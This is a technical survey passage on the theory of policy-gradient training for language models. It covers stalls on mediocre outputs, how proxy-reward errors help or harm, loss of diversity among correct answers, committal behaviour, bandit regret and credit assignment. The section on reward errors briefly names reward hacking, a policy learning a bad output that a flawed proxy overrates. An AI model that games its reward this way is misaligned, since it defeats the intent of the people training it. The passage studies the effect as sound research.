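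Starting from a uniform distribution avoids the problem. With $K$ outputs, the probability of the best one never falls below $1/K$, and the gap after $t$ steps is at most $5K^2/t$. This guarantee is of little use for a language model, because the number of possible responses is enormous and developers have spent a great deal on pretraining, which makes the starting distribution non-uniform.

Another remedy is to add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out the policy's probabilities are. Mei and colleagues proved that the policy then converges exponentially fast, but to a softmax of the rewards divided by $\tau$, the strength of the bonus, which is the optimal policy once the bonus is included. For rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 and $\tau = 0.1$, this policy gives the best output a probability of only 0.73. A smaller $\tau$ brings that probability closer to 1. One could also train with the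 bonus first and then switch it off, but their bound on the length of the first stage grows like $e^{1/\tau}$.

### Why probability collects on mediocre outputs

The worst output contributes as much to the slow start in the three-output example as the mediocre one does. When the policy almost always produces the mediocre output, $V$ is close to 0.9. The mediocre output's logit rises if $V$ is below 0.9 and falls if $V$ is above it, and the worst output pulls $V$ below. If we remove the worst output and give its 0.01 probability to the mediocre one, $V$ becomes 0.901. The mediocre output's logit then falls at a rate of 0.00099 and the best output's rises at the same rate, so probability moves toward the best output from the start, though still slowly.

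With all three outputs, the best output's logit grows faster than the mediocre one's only once the best output is about 4.5 times as likely as the worst. Training does reach this ratio, because the worst output loses probability faster than the best one does. If the mediocre output's reward were 0.99 instead of 0.9, the required ratio would be about 50.

Mei and Osband (2026) proposed a remedy based on this observation in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*. They multiply each output's term in the gradient by a gate that depends on the output's advantage times its surprisal, $-\log \pi_a$. In the sharpest version, the gate removes the terms for all outputs with negative advantages. In the three-output example, this changes the mediocre output's logit gradient from +0.00784 to −0.00090, while the best output's is almost unchanged at +0.00099. From the starting point where ordinary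 policy gradient needed more than 7,000 steps, a softer version of the method escaped much faster.

Their theory is less complete than this example suggests. They prove that the time to escape a mediocre output grows only with the logarithm of how much likelier that output is than the best one. But their bound also divides by the total probability of all the other outputs, so a policy that starts out nearly certain of the mediocre output can take very long to escape. They also construct a problem with shared parameters in which the method can settle on a suboptimal policy. The method still beat ordinary policy gradient when both trained a small neural network on handwritten digits.

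Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that the ordinary attraction can delay training for an arbitrarily long time. They compare two runs of gradient flow from the same starting policy, one maximising the true reward and the other maximising an incorrect reward that gives the mediocre output the lowest score. If $p_0$ is the best output's initial probability, the run on the true reward takes at least on the order of $p_0^{-14/13}$ to get close to the best reward, while the run on the incorrect reward takes at most on the order of $p_0^{-1}$. The difference grows without limit as $p_0$ shrinks.

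In the run on the true reward, the mediocre output's logit grows much faster than the best output's. The best output loses probability until the policy is almost certain of the mediocre one, and the gradient then nearly vanishes. The true reward starts with the higher variance under the policy, so the initial spread of rewards isn't the cause. That variance collapses as the probability concentrates on the mediocre output.

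"Arbitrarily long" needs some care, because the two exponents differ by only 1/13. Leaving constants aside, $p_0$ must be about $10^{-13}$ before the proved ratio between the times reaches 10. The theorem also assumes a start that already gives the mediocre output a probability of at least 0.88. But the lower bound needn't be tight, and the effect is easy to see in milder conditions. Shang and colleagues gave the best output a reward of 1, the mediocre one 0.8 and three others −1. From a start of 0.5 on the mediocre output and 0.05 to 0.15 on the best, the policy stalled on the mediocre output, for longer when the best output started out rarer. Lowering the mediocre reward to −1 removed the stall. They saw the same pattern with sampled gradients. (Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which the best output's probability becomes exponentially small, which they call coverage collapse.)

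Shared parameters can make the attraction stronger or weaker. Shang and colleagues give each output a feature vector $\phi(a)$ and let its logit be the inner product of $\phi(a)$ with the parameters. The logit equation then gains terms for the other outputs:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,(\text{logit of } a) = \sum_b \pi_b\,(r_b - V)\,\langle \phi(a), \phi(b)\rangle.$$

If the best and mediocre outputs have opposed features (a negative inner product), raising the mediocre output lowers the best one, and the policy may never reach the best output. If their features are similar, raising the mediocre output also raises the best one. If their features are very similar, punishing the mediocre output can keep the policy from ever reaching the best one.

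### Which reward errors do harm

Developers rarely have the true reward. They train on a proxy, such as a model of human preferences or a set of unit tests, and usually judge it by how closely it agrees with the true reward. If a wrong reward can speed up training, agreement is the wrong thing to measure. Shang and colleagues use the logit equation to sort reward errors by their effect on the true reward:

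| Error in the proxy reward | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong reward that is still below the policy's initial average | Usually benign | The advantage stays negative, so the output doesn't attract probability |
| A wrong reward for a very unlikely output | Benign for a time | The output's own probability scales its effect on the gradient |
| A low reward for a mediocre output that is likelier than the best | Can be beneficial | The policy no longer stalls on it |
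| A middling reward for a bad output that is likelier than the best | Can be harmful | The policy stalls on it |
| A reward for a bad output that exceeds the best output's | Can be harmful | The policy learns to produce the bad output, which is known as reward hacking |

The top row relies on expected reward never falling under gradient flow, so an output whose reward starts below average stays below average. It can still become more likely if it shares features with a good output, and the error does matter if the output was in fact the best one. For features of length 1, the guarantee for unlikely outputs covers only short runs unless the outputs are extremely rare, because the highest probability it allows them shrinks like $e^{-10T}$ with training time $T$.

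Shang and colleagues tested the idea on four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They trained each with 13 reward models on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and used a separate reward model to stand in for the true reward. The standard measure of a reward model is ranking accuracy, the share of examples in which it scores the preferred response highest. Their harm-aware version doesn't penalize a wrong ranking if every rejected response scores below the policy's average, since training shouldn't make those responses more likely.

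The harm-aware version was usually better at predicting which reward models would help, but its correlation with the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Another variant, which gave less weight to improbable responses, didn't consistently help, even though errors on such responses matter little in theory. The logit equation evidently captures only part of what makes a reward model useful.

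InternLM2-1.8B-Reward, one of the 13 reward models, had such different effects on two policies that no measure that ignores the policy could predict both. Its ranking accuracy was 0.828, better than that of most of the others. When Shang and colleagues used it to train OLMo-2-1B, it produced the largest gain of all 13, 0.281. When they used it to train Llama-3.2-1B, the true reward fell by 1.945, while the other twelve reward models all raised it by between 0.35 and 0.46.

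The theory is also relevant to partial credit. Shang and colleagues added two constraints to each prompt, such as requiring the response to start with a verb, and trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each constraint satisfied, so responses that satisfied only one corresponded to the theorem's mediocre outputs. The other version gave 1 for satisfying both constraints and 0 otherwise. When the model initially satisfied both constraints about equally often, either reward tended to work. When one constraint was much easier than the other, partial credit could leave the model satisfying only the easy one.

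With all-or-nothing reward in the same experiment, the model learned both constraints in roughly half the runs and neither in the rest, because success depended on sampling enough fully correct responses. With other pairs of constraints, the model learned both from partial credit even though one started out much easier, while all-or-nothing reward sometimes failed. Partial credit seems to do worst when fully correct responses are rare but still frequent enough to be sampled.

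### Two equally correct answers

So far there has been one best output, so the only question was how long training takes to find it. If two outputs tie for best, there is also the question of implicit bias, which has a full answer when gradients are exact.

Let outputs $a$ and $b$ both be correct with reward 1, and let a third output be wrong with reward 0. Expected reward $V$ is then the accuracy, $\pi_a + \pi_b$. Any policy with $V = 1$ is optimal, however it divides the probability between $a$ and $b$. The logit equation gives

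$$\frac{d\theta_a}{dt} = \pi_a(1-V), \qquad \frac{d\theta_b}{dt} = \pi_b(1-V).$$

Now write $\pi_a = e^{\theta_a}/Z$, where $Z$ is the sum of the exponentials of all three logits. Then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,e^{-\theta_a} = -e^{-\theta_a}\,\frac{e^{\theta_a}}{Z}\,(1-V) = -\frac{1-V}{Z}.$$

The right-hand side doesn't mention $a$, so $e^{-\theta_b}$ changes at exactly the same rate. The difference between them therefore never changes:

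$$e^{-\theta_a} - e^{-\theta_b} = \text{constant}.$$

Suppose $a$ starts out more likely than $b$. As the accuracy approaches 1, $\theta_a$ grows without limit and $e^{-\theta_a}$ goes to zero. Since the difference between $e^{-\theta_a}$ and $e^{-\theta_b}$ is fixed, $e^{-\theta_b}$ approaches a positive constant, so $\theta_b$ approaches a finite value. The ratio of the two probabilities, $e^{\theta_a - \theta_b}$, then goes to infinity. In the limit, the answer that was more likely at the start ends up with all the probability, however small its lead was.

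The sum of the logits also stays constant, because the three logit gradients add up to zero. Together, the two conserved quantities determine the whole path. Starting from 0.3 and 0.1 on the correct answers and 0.6 on the wrong one, they give:

| Accuracy | Likelier correct answer | Other correct answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (start) | 0.300 | 0.100 | 3 |
| 90% | 0.800 | 0.100 | 8 |
| 99% | 0.950 | 0.040 | 24 |
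| 99.9% | 0.986 | 0.013 | 74 |
| 100% (limit) | 1 | 0 | ∞ |

Nearly all the gain in accuracy up to 90% comes from the correct answer that was already more likely. After that, the other correct answer loses probability even though it always earns full reward.

The closest published result comes from Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*. They show that the objective is indifferent to how a policy divides its probability among correct answers. They also show that under GRPO the expected change in the log-ratio of two correct answers is proportional to the difference between their probabilities. The exact-gradient version follows at once from the logit equation:

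$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_a}{\pi_b} = (1-V)(\pi_a - \pi_b).$$

In a test with three correct outputs, small enough to observe the whole policy, the probability ended up on the output that was most likely at the start. This may be due more to the softmax than to the reward. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) proves that, in a model similar to a transformer's attention layer, gradient flow on a logistic loss also preserves the initial order of a softmax's scores and pushes them apart.

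Replacing reward with the log-likelihood of success doesn't remove this bias. On a single prompt, it multiplies every logit's gradient by the same factor, $1/V$, so the policy follows the same path at a different speed. Dividing the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO does, also changes only the speed when gradients are exact. In contrast, the supervised loss on a dataset where $a$ and $b$ appear equally often has a single optimal policy, with a probability of one half on each answer, and gradient descent approaches it from any start. An entropy bonus also brings equally good answers to equal probability.

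Several equally good actions also complicate proofs of convergence. In a bandit, using the total probability of all the best outputs repairs the Łojasiewicz inequality. It is less clear whether this works with several states. *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde* (2021) questions whether the proof by Mei and colleagues handles that case, and attributes the difficulty in its own proof to training that commits to one optimal action at another's expense. *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies* (2021) finds the opposite preference, toward high-entropy optimal policies, in a method that trains a value estimate alongside the policy.

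Language models do lose variety among their correct answers. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (Lochab et al., 2026) compares correct solutions from a Qwen2.5 model before and after GRPO, on problems the model solved at least twice in eight attempts. Diversity fell on all six mathematics benchmarks by all three measures. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, one measure fell from 0.59 to 0.38. This fits the derivation, but real training also involves sampling noise and shared parameters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. To preserve diversity, Lochab and colleagues add a penalty to GRPO that favours an even split among correct answers. On problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, this raised the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts by up to 10 percentage points.

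## The same choice when outputs must be sampled

An exact gradient uses the reward of every output, including outputs the policy would almost never produce. In practice, a policy-gradient method can use an output's reward only after the policy samples that output. An unlucky run of samples can therefore push the policy toward worse outputs and make it unlikely to sample the better ones that would correct the mistake.

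### How a lucky draw feeds on itself

Suppose a policy chooses between two outputs with rewards of 1 and 0.8, each starting with a probability of one half. We train it using REINFORCE with no baseline and a learning rate of 1. Because both rewards are positive, whichever output the policy samples becomes more likely. If it samples the worse output first, that output's probability rises to 0.69. A second draw of the same output raises it to 0.79, and a third to 0.84. The policy samples the worse output on all of its first three draws 27% of the time, compared with 12.5% if the probabilities stayed at one half.

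The average update still favours the better output at every point, as it does with exact gradients. But its size is proportional to the product of the two outputs' probabilities, so after three bad draws it is little more than half as large as at the start.

Suppose a supervised dataset labels the same question with each output half the time, and that chance has again pushed the model's probabilities to 0.84 and 0.16. Training on the label the model considers less likely moves each logit by 0.84, while training on the more likely one moves it by only 0.16. The dataset supplies both labels equally often, so the model soon drifts back towards one half. In REINFORCE, a draw of the less likely output would move the logits just as far, but the policy produces that output only 16% of the time.

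### Faster methods can commit to the wrong output

The loop is much more dangerous for methods that are meant to be fast. With exact gradients, ordinary policy gradient is slow because each logit's growth is scaled by the output's own probability. Natural policy gradient removes that factor by measuring step size by the change in the policy's probabilities instead of its logits, so each logit grows in proportion to its output's reward, however rare that output is. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) proved in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* that the error of natural policy gradient shrinks exponentially, compared with $1/t$ for the ordinary method. Dividing the ordinary gradient by its length also gives an exponential rate.

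Both of these faster methods can fail when outputs are sampled. The natural policy gradient update requires the reward of every output, but a sample provides only one. Dividing that reward by the output's probability gives an estimate that is correct on average. The table shows what happens in the example above if the policy keeps drawing the worse output, with the same learning rate for both methods.

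| Draws in a row | Better output's probability, ordinary | Chance of such a run, ordinary | Better output's probability, natural | Chance of such a run, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 50% | 17% | 50% |
| 3 | 16% | 27% | 3% | 39% |
| 10 | 6% | 13% | 0.01% | 36% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 3% | about $10^{-35}$ | 36% |

Under the natural method, more than a third of runs never sample the better output. A smaller learning rate makes this less likely (at 0.1 the chance is below one in a thousand) but not impossible.

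Mei, Dai and colleagues turned this into a general test. They suppose that the policy samples one fixed output forever and measure how fast the total probability of the other outputs shrinks. If it shrinks like $1/t^\alpha$, the method's committal rate for that output is $\alpha$. The chance of sampling one output forever is the product of its probabilities over all steps. That product is positive only if the other outputs' probabilities add up to a finite total over all steps, which happens when $\alpha > 1$ but not when $\alpha = 1$. A method that is certain to find the best output must therefore have a committal rate of at most 1 for every worse one. Ordinary policy gradient has a rate of exactly 1. The two faster methods have an infinite rate, and each can converge to any output, even the worst.

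A low committal rate isn't enough by itself, since a method that never changes the policy has a rate of zero. The paper also proves that no method in a broad class can both be certain of finding the best output and have any chance of converging faster than $1/t$, unless it has outside information about which outputs are better. The theorem assumes noise-free rewards, so the difficulty comes entirely from choosing what to sample.

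The paper suggests that this is why results in reinforcement learning depend so much on the random seed, since PPO and similar methods descend from natural policy gradient. PPO also has clipping and a learned baseline, which the theorem doesn't model, so this explanation is plausible but not proved. Running several copies and keeping the best helps. If each run has a 40% chance of failing, the chance that ten independent runs all fail is about 1 in 10,000.

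### Baselines with the same variance, different final policies

*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) found that two baselines can perform differently even when they leave the same variance. Noise reduction, the usual justification for baselines, therefore doesn't fully explain their effect.

Chung and colleagues' first experiment used three outputs with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and natural policy gradient with a step size of 0.025. The starting policy gave the best output a probability of 0.6%, the second-best 12% and the worst 88%. The variance of the gradient estimate is a quadratic function of the baseline, so baselines equally far above and below the minimum-variance baseline give equal variance. They tried baselines one half above and one half below it, and plotted 15 runs for each version. All 15 runs with the higher baseline reached the best output, but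 some runs with the lower baseline, and some with the minimum-variance baseline, settled on the second-best.

The sign of the update explains the difference. If the baseline is below an output's reward, sampling that output makes it more likely, and a low enough baseline makes this true of every output. Chung and colleagues call the result committal behaviour. A high baseline makes most sampled outputs less likely, so the policy samples others more often. Convergence may take longer, but the policy is less likely to get stuck.

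In a second test, Chung and colleagues used two outputs, with rewards of 1 and 0, and a baseline of −1, so even the output with reward 0 scored above the baseline. They ran natural policy gradient 100 times for 200 steps at each of three step sizes. The share of runs that settled on the wrong output rose with the step size, from 5% to 14% to 22%.

They also proved that the minimum-variance baseline can fail with positive probability in a three-output problem where a noisier baseline succeeds with probability 1. The noisier baseline lies between the two highest rewards, for example at 0.85 when the rewards are 1, 0.7 and 0. Every update then makes the best output more likely, because sampling it raises its logit and sampling any other output lowers that output's logit. Choosing such a baseline requires knowing in advance roughly what the highest reward is.

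Expected reward is a more practical choice, and all 15 runs with it reached the best output. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) later proved that this baseline makes sampled natural policy gradient converge to the best output at a rate of $1/t$. The variance remains unbounded with or without it, so noise reduction can't be the reason. The baseline works by making the updates less aggressive. (GRPO's group mean is an estimate of the same quantity from a few samples.)

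Chung and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a 10-by-10 grid of four rooms, where goals with rewards of 0.3 and 0.6 lay near the start and one with a reward of 1 lay in the farthest room. They averaged 50 runs per baseline and computed the value of each action exactly, so that errors in value estimates wouldn't affect the comparison. When they lowered the minimum-variance baseline by 1, the policy got stuck and didn't reach any goal in the time allowed. Policies trained with higher baselines received more reward, though they didn't fully converge to the best route.

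Chung and colleagues proved that breaking the feedback loop fixes the problem, as expected if the loop is the cause. When a separate distribution chooses the samples and the rewards are reweighted to correct for this, natural policy gradient converges with any bounded baseline, as long as no output's chance of selection shrinks as fast as $1/\sqrt{t}$. This condition is easy to meet with three outputs, but if a language model's every possible response had a reasonable chance of selection, almost all the samples would be gibberish.

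### Why the ordinary method converges

Ordinary policy gradient passes the committal test, but that doesn't prove it converges. The standard analysis of noisy gradient steps compares the progress from a step, which is proportional to the squared gradient, with the damage from noise. If the noise stays constant while the gradient vanishes, the damage eventually exceeds the progress, so the learning rate is usually reduced over time. Even then, the analysis usually shows only that the gradient goes to zero, which also happens as a policy becomes certain of a wrong output.

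Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, showed that the noise doesn't stay constant. Take two outputs with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$ and rewards of at most 1. The policy samples the common output often, but its updates are tiny. It makes large updates on the rare output, but seldom. For a learning rate of 1, the average squared length of an update is at most

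$$p \cdot 2(1-p)^2 + (1-p)\cdot 2p^2 = 2p(1-p),$$

which is 0.5 when the outputs are equally likely and 0.02 when one of them has a probability of 0.99. The length of the true gradient is also proportional to $p(1-p)$. The curvature of expected reward is at most three times that length, so the damage from noise, roughly curvature times the squared update, shrinks as fast as the progress does. A small enough constant learning rate therefore suffices.

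Unlike the noise in least squares, this noise fades whenever the policy is nearly certain of one output, even if that output is wrong. The proof therefore also has to show that the policy keeps exploring. Mei, Zhong and colleagues showed that no output's probability falls faster than $1/t$, so the policy samples every output infinitely often. They concluded that the error shrinks like $1/t$, with a constant that depends on the problem and the starting point.

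A year later, *Small steps no more* (Mei, Dai, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) dropped the condition on the learning rate. If no two outputs have the same average reward, ordinary policy gradient converges to the best one with probability 1 at any constant learning rate.

The central step is a proof by contradiction that the policy can't sample just one output forever. Suppose that from some point on it samples only output $i$. Then the probabilities of the other outputs must add up to a finite total over all steps, since otherwise the policy would keep sampling them. Those outputs' logits move in proportion to their probabilities, so they stay bounded. The logit of $i$ moves in proportion to one minus its own probability, which equals the sum of the other probabilities at each step, so it stays bounded too. But with all the logits bounded, every output keeps at least some fixed positive probability,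 so the policy would sample all of them infinitely often.

With two outputs, the policy samples both infinitely often, and the better output's logit rises on average at every step, so its probability converges to 1.

### Certain convergence with poor regret

This guarantee does not bound how long learning takes. Bandit theorists usually measure regret, the total reward lost over $n$ rounds compared with always choosing the best output. A good method's regret grows like $\log n$. If regret grows in proportion to $n$ over some horizon, the method is still losing a fixed amount per round during that time.

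A method can converge in every run and still have large expected regret. Suppose a fraction $n^{-1/3}$ of runs are still stuck on a wrong output after $n$ rounds. That fraction goes to zero, so every run eventually escapes. But after a million rounds, 1% of runs are still stuck, and expected regret up to round $n$ grows like $n^{2/3}$, far faster than $\log n$. Jia and Ouyang (2026), in *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits*, identify rare runs of this kind as the obstacle to a logarithmic guarantee at arbitrary learning rates.

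Baudry, Johnson and colleagues showed in 2025 that the learning rate affects regret. Tor Lattimore, a researcher at Google DeepMind, describes their results in two 2026 papers. According to *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, they showed that with two outputs, regret is logarithmic for learning rates up to the gap between the rewards, but can fail to be logarithmic above that. With $k$ outputs, the rate must shrink at least like $1/k$. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* adds that for learning rates above $3\log(3)/(k-1)$, about 0.03 for 100 outputs, they found a problem with regret of at least order $n^{2/3}$, even though the gap is at least one half. They also found a small flaw in the 2023 proof by Mei, Zhong and colleagues. Lattimore thinks the corrected argument probably gives regret that grows like a power of $\log n$.

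Lattimore's own first result replaces the jumps of the algorithm with a continuous random path that has the same average motion and the same variance. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the two highest average rewards. If

$$\eta \le \frac{\Delta^2}{8\log(2n^2)},$$

then expected regret is at most of order $k \log(k)\log(n)/\eta$. For a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, the logarithm is about 28.3, so the learning rate can be at most $0.01/226.6$, or about 0.00004. With two outputs, anything just below 0.1 would do.

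The second paper proves the same kind of bound for the ordinary step-by-step algorithm and allows ties for the best output. Its condition on the learning rate also involves the largest gap. With ten outputs, a smallest gap of 0.1 and a largest gap of 1, the condition requires a learning rate of about 0.000005 for a million rounds.

Such small steps give a weak guarantee. With three outputs and a gap of 0.1, the explicit constants in the continuous-time proof bound the regret over a million rounds by about 31 million. Regret over that many rounds cannot exceed one million, so the bound is uninformative until the horizon reaches around 50 million rounds.

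### Picking a winner at random

The proof may be loose, but the dependence on $\Delta^2$ is real, at least in continuous time. Lattimore demonstrates this with one best output, a second that is worse by a tiny gap $\Delta$, and many others that are worse by 1. On average, the best output's logit gains on the second-best's at the rate

$$\eta\,\big[\pi_2\,\Delta + (\pi_1 - \pi_2)\,R\big],$$

where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are their probabilities and $R$ is the expected loss per round under the current policy. The first term always favours the best output. The second favours whichever of the two is ahead. While the policy still spends most of its probability on bad outputs, $R$ is close to 1. If $\Delta$ is 0.002, the second-best output then needs a lead of only about 0.2% to outweigh the first term and start pulling away.

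With exact gradients and an equal start, the best output would never fall behind the second-best. Sampling noise can put either one ahead, and the second term then amplifies the lead. By the time the bad outputs have almost no probability, one of the top two has nearly all of it. Lattimore's informal calculation uses the ratio $2\Delta/\sqrt{\eta}$ to compare the best output's true advantage with the noise. For a gap $\Delta$ of 0.002 and a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.01, the ratio is 0.04, and the second-best output ends up with nearly all the probability about 48% of the time. Reducing this to about 2% requires a learning rate of $\Delta^2$, or 0.000004.

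After a wrong choice, the best output's probability can be as low as $1/n$, and the policy has at least an even chance of not recovering within the $n$ rounds. The full theorem gives expected regret proportional to $n\Delta$ for any learning rate between a constant times $\Delta^2$ and a constant divided by $k$. This failure doesn't occur with only two outputs, because $R$ is then $\pi_2\Delta$ and the best output always gains on average.

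Lattimore also ran the ordinary discrete algorithm on this problem, with a gap of 0.002 and six learning rates, and plotted 40 runs that illustrate the same behaviour. Results from a version with three outputs suggested that the effect requires more than three. When the policy fails to tell the two best outputs apart and ends up with the second-best, it loses only 0.002 per round.

None of this contradicts *Small steps no more*. Lattimore's theorem requires the number of outputs to be at least a constant times $\log(n/\Delta)$, so for a fixed number of outputs it covers only horizons up to a length exponential in that number. Over longer horizons, the policy can recover, and it is guaranteed to do so eventually.

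In a July 2026 paper, Jia and Ouyang prove logarithmic regret with a learning rate of order $\Delta/k$, which doesn't have to shrink as the horizon grows. Their argument works in both continuous and discrete time. For ten outputs, a smallest gap of 0.1 and rewards between 0 and 1, a learning rate of 0.005 is small enough, about a thousand times what Lattimore's discrete theorem allows. But the same exponential appears in their bound, in a term that grows with the number of outputs but not with the horizon. If the largest gap is 1, that term is about $7 \times 10^{14}$, so for any run shorter than that many rounds, the bound is weaker than the obvious limit of one unit of regret per round.

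## Reward that arrives only at the end of a long sequence

In a bandit problem, each reward follows a single decision, so it can be attributed to that decision. A language model that writes a 1,000-token solution makes 1,000 decisions and may receive a single reward for all of them. Credit assignment is the problem of determining how much each decision contributed to the result.

Policy gradient doesn't try to work this out. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the REINFORCE update is proportional to

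$$r(x,y)\,\sum_{t} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$. Every token gets the same multiplier. If a solution fails because of a sign error at token 400 and its advantage is negative, the update pushes down all 1,000 tokens, including the 399 sound ones before the error. Over many samples this averages out, because sound steps turn up more often in solutions that succeed. But the longer the sequence, the less a single mark reveals about any one step. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, gives the example of a long task with tools, where one wrong call in the third turn brings the same penalty on dozens of correct actions that follow.

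More samples reduce the noise. They don't help if the average gradient is itself close to zero.

### A chain with almost no gradient

Suppose a task has 20 steps with four actions each. One action is right at each step, and any wrong action ends the attempt with no reward. A softmax policy that starts out uniform completes the task with probability $(1/4)^{20}$, about $9 \times 10^{-13}$. If someone labelled the right action at every step, the cross-entropy gradient for its logit would be $1 - 1/4 = 0.75$. The gradient of expected reward is 0.75 times $9 \times 10^{-13}$, because a right action earns the reward only if the other 19 are right too. The logarithm in cross-entropy turns the product of probabilities into a sum, so the gradient at each step doesn't depend on the probabilities at the other steps.

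*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2019) proves a general result of this kind. It uses a row of $H+2$ states in which one action moves right, three move left, and only the right-hand end gives a reward. Each step of delay multiplies the reward by a discount factor of $H/(H+1)$, so the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter, is $H+1$. If the policy moves right with probability below 1/4 in every state, the gradient's length is at most $(1/3)^{H/4}$ once the chain is long enough. For $H = 1{,}000$ that is below $10^{-119}$, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The policy's value is still at least 125 below the best possible. The second derivatives are just as small, so methods that use curvature to escape flat regions don't help. The theorem treats the probabilities themselves as the parameters, but using a softmax can only shrink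 the gradient further.

These are exact gradients. With sampling, the policy would usually receive no reward. Even with $H = 20$, a policy that moves right a quarter of the time reaches the far end on about one in five billion trips out from the start.

Some algorithms can solve the chain with a number of samples that grows only polynomially with its length, though. They keep track of which states they know and deliberately head for unfamiliar ones. Policy gradient fails because it strengthens only behaviour that already earns reward. Starting some training episodes near the goal can also help, much as short training examples can help a language model. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* proves a polynomial bound for a version of policy gradient that adjusts the action probabilities directly, if training starts often enough in the states the best policy visits.

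### Doubly exponential time

For softmax policies, the same paper proved that exact policy gradient eventually finds the best policy if episodes can start in every state. It gave no rate, but conjectured that convergence could be exponentially slow. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, proved that convergence can be even slower than that.

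Delayed reward is difficult because the value of an action depends on what the policy does afterwards. Suppose a policy can stop and collect 0.5, or go on to a second choice between +1 and −1. Going on is the best action, but if the policy makes the second choice at random, going on is worth 0 on average. Policy gradient therefore makes going on less likely until the policy picks +1 more than 75% of the time at the second choice. By then, going on may be rare, and as in a bandit, the logit of a rare action changes slowly.

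Li and colleagues link many such choices into a chain. At each link, the best action pays nothing immediately but leads, if the policy keeps choosing well, to a reward of about 1. The other two actions offer about 0.5 straight away, and one of them also has a small chance of jumping two links ahead. The best action at each link keeps losing probability until the policy has nearly mastered the link two places closer to the reward. The longer that takes, the rarer the best action becomes and the longer it needs to recover. If $T_s$ is the time needed to learn the link $s$ places from the reward, then up to a constant factor

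$$T_s \ge T_{s-2}^{\,1.5}.$$

Ignoring constants, if one link takes a million iterations, the next in this sequence takes a billion, the one after that about $3 \times 10^{13}$, and the next about $2 \times 10^{20}$. The problem contains many copies of the first links to make them slow. The policy rarely visits each copy, so the gradient for that copy is small.

With $|\mathcal S|$ states, a step size of $\eta$ and an effective horizon of $h$, the number of iterations needed to bring the average gap in value down to 0.07 is at least

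$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|\mathcal S|^{\,2^{c_2 h}}$$

for some positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$. This holds with exact gradients, a uniform starting policy, episodes that start uniformly across states, and at most three actions per state. So neither sampling noise nor a bad start causes the delay. Labels would remove it, because a label for the best action at one link is correct whatever the policy does at the others.

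Natural policy gradient also avoids the delay when gradients are exact. Its iteration count doesn't depend on the number of states and grows only with the square of the effective horizon. Li and colleagues see this as a reason for the practical success of PPO and similar methods, although natural policy gradient can commit to a wrong output when it estimates gradients from samples. Their problem is a carefully tuned worst case, and they don't give values for the constants, so the theorem can't be used to predict how long an ordinary task will take.

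### Prompts the base model can already answer

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu study a setting closer to a language model. The response has $N$ tokens, each chosen from $k$ possibilities, and each prompt $x$ has one correct response $y^*$. A fixed function $\phi$ turns the prompt and the text so far into features of length at most 1, and training adjusts only a final linear layer $w$:

$$p_w(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) = \frac{\exp\langle w, \phi(x, y_{<i}, y_i)\rangle}{\sum_{y'} \exp\langle w, \phi(x, y_{<i}, y')\rangle}.$$

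They assume a margin $\gamma$, meaning that some weight vector of length 1 scores the correct next token at least $\gamma$ above every alternative at every position, given that the earlier tokens are correct. This extends the separability condition from logistic regression to sequences. With labels, stochastic gradient descent with a suitable learning rate reaches an error of $\varepsilon$ after about $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ examples. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of examples doesn't depend on the length of the response.

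With a reward only for a fully correct response, the result depends on how often the model samples one. Let $s_\alpha$ be the share of prompts on which the sampling policy always gives the correct response a probability of at least $\alpha$. After $T$ updates, the average error on those prompts is at most about

$$\frac{1}{s_\alpha\,\alpha\,\gamma^2\,T}.$$

If half the prompts have a success probability of at least 1%, training needs about 200 times as many updates as it would with labels. This takes much more compute but is feasible, and the sequence length $N$ affects the number of updates only through $\alpha$.

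The proof avoids the non-concavity of expected reward by changing the algorithm. The responses can come from a separate sampling policy, such as an even mixture of the base model and uniform guessing, and the update doesn't correct for the difference between that policy and the one being trained. Since only correct samples change the weights, the method amounts to supervised learning with most of the labels missing, and it descends a series of convex losses. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also analyse the fully on-policy method, which behaves similarly but has a slower proven rate.

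### The barrier beyond them

To bound the error over all prompts, they define the likelihood quantile of a base model $q$:

$$Q_q(\varepsilon) = \sup\big\{\alpha : \Pr_x\big[q(y^* \mid x) \le \alpha\big] \le \varepsilon\big\}.$$

The quantile is the lowest probability of a correct answer from the base model that remains after setting aside the fraction $\varepsilon$ of prompts with the lowest probabilities. Response coverage instead averages the reciprocal of this probability across all prompts. If 90 of 100 prompts have a success probability of 0.3, five have 0.001, and five have $10^{-20}$, the quantile is 0.3 at $\varepsilon = 12\%$, 0.001 at 7%, and $10^{-20}$ at 3%.

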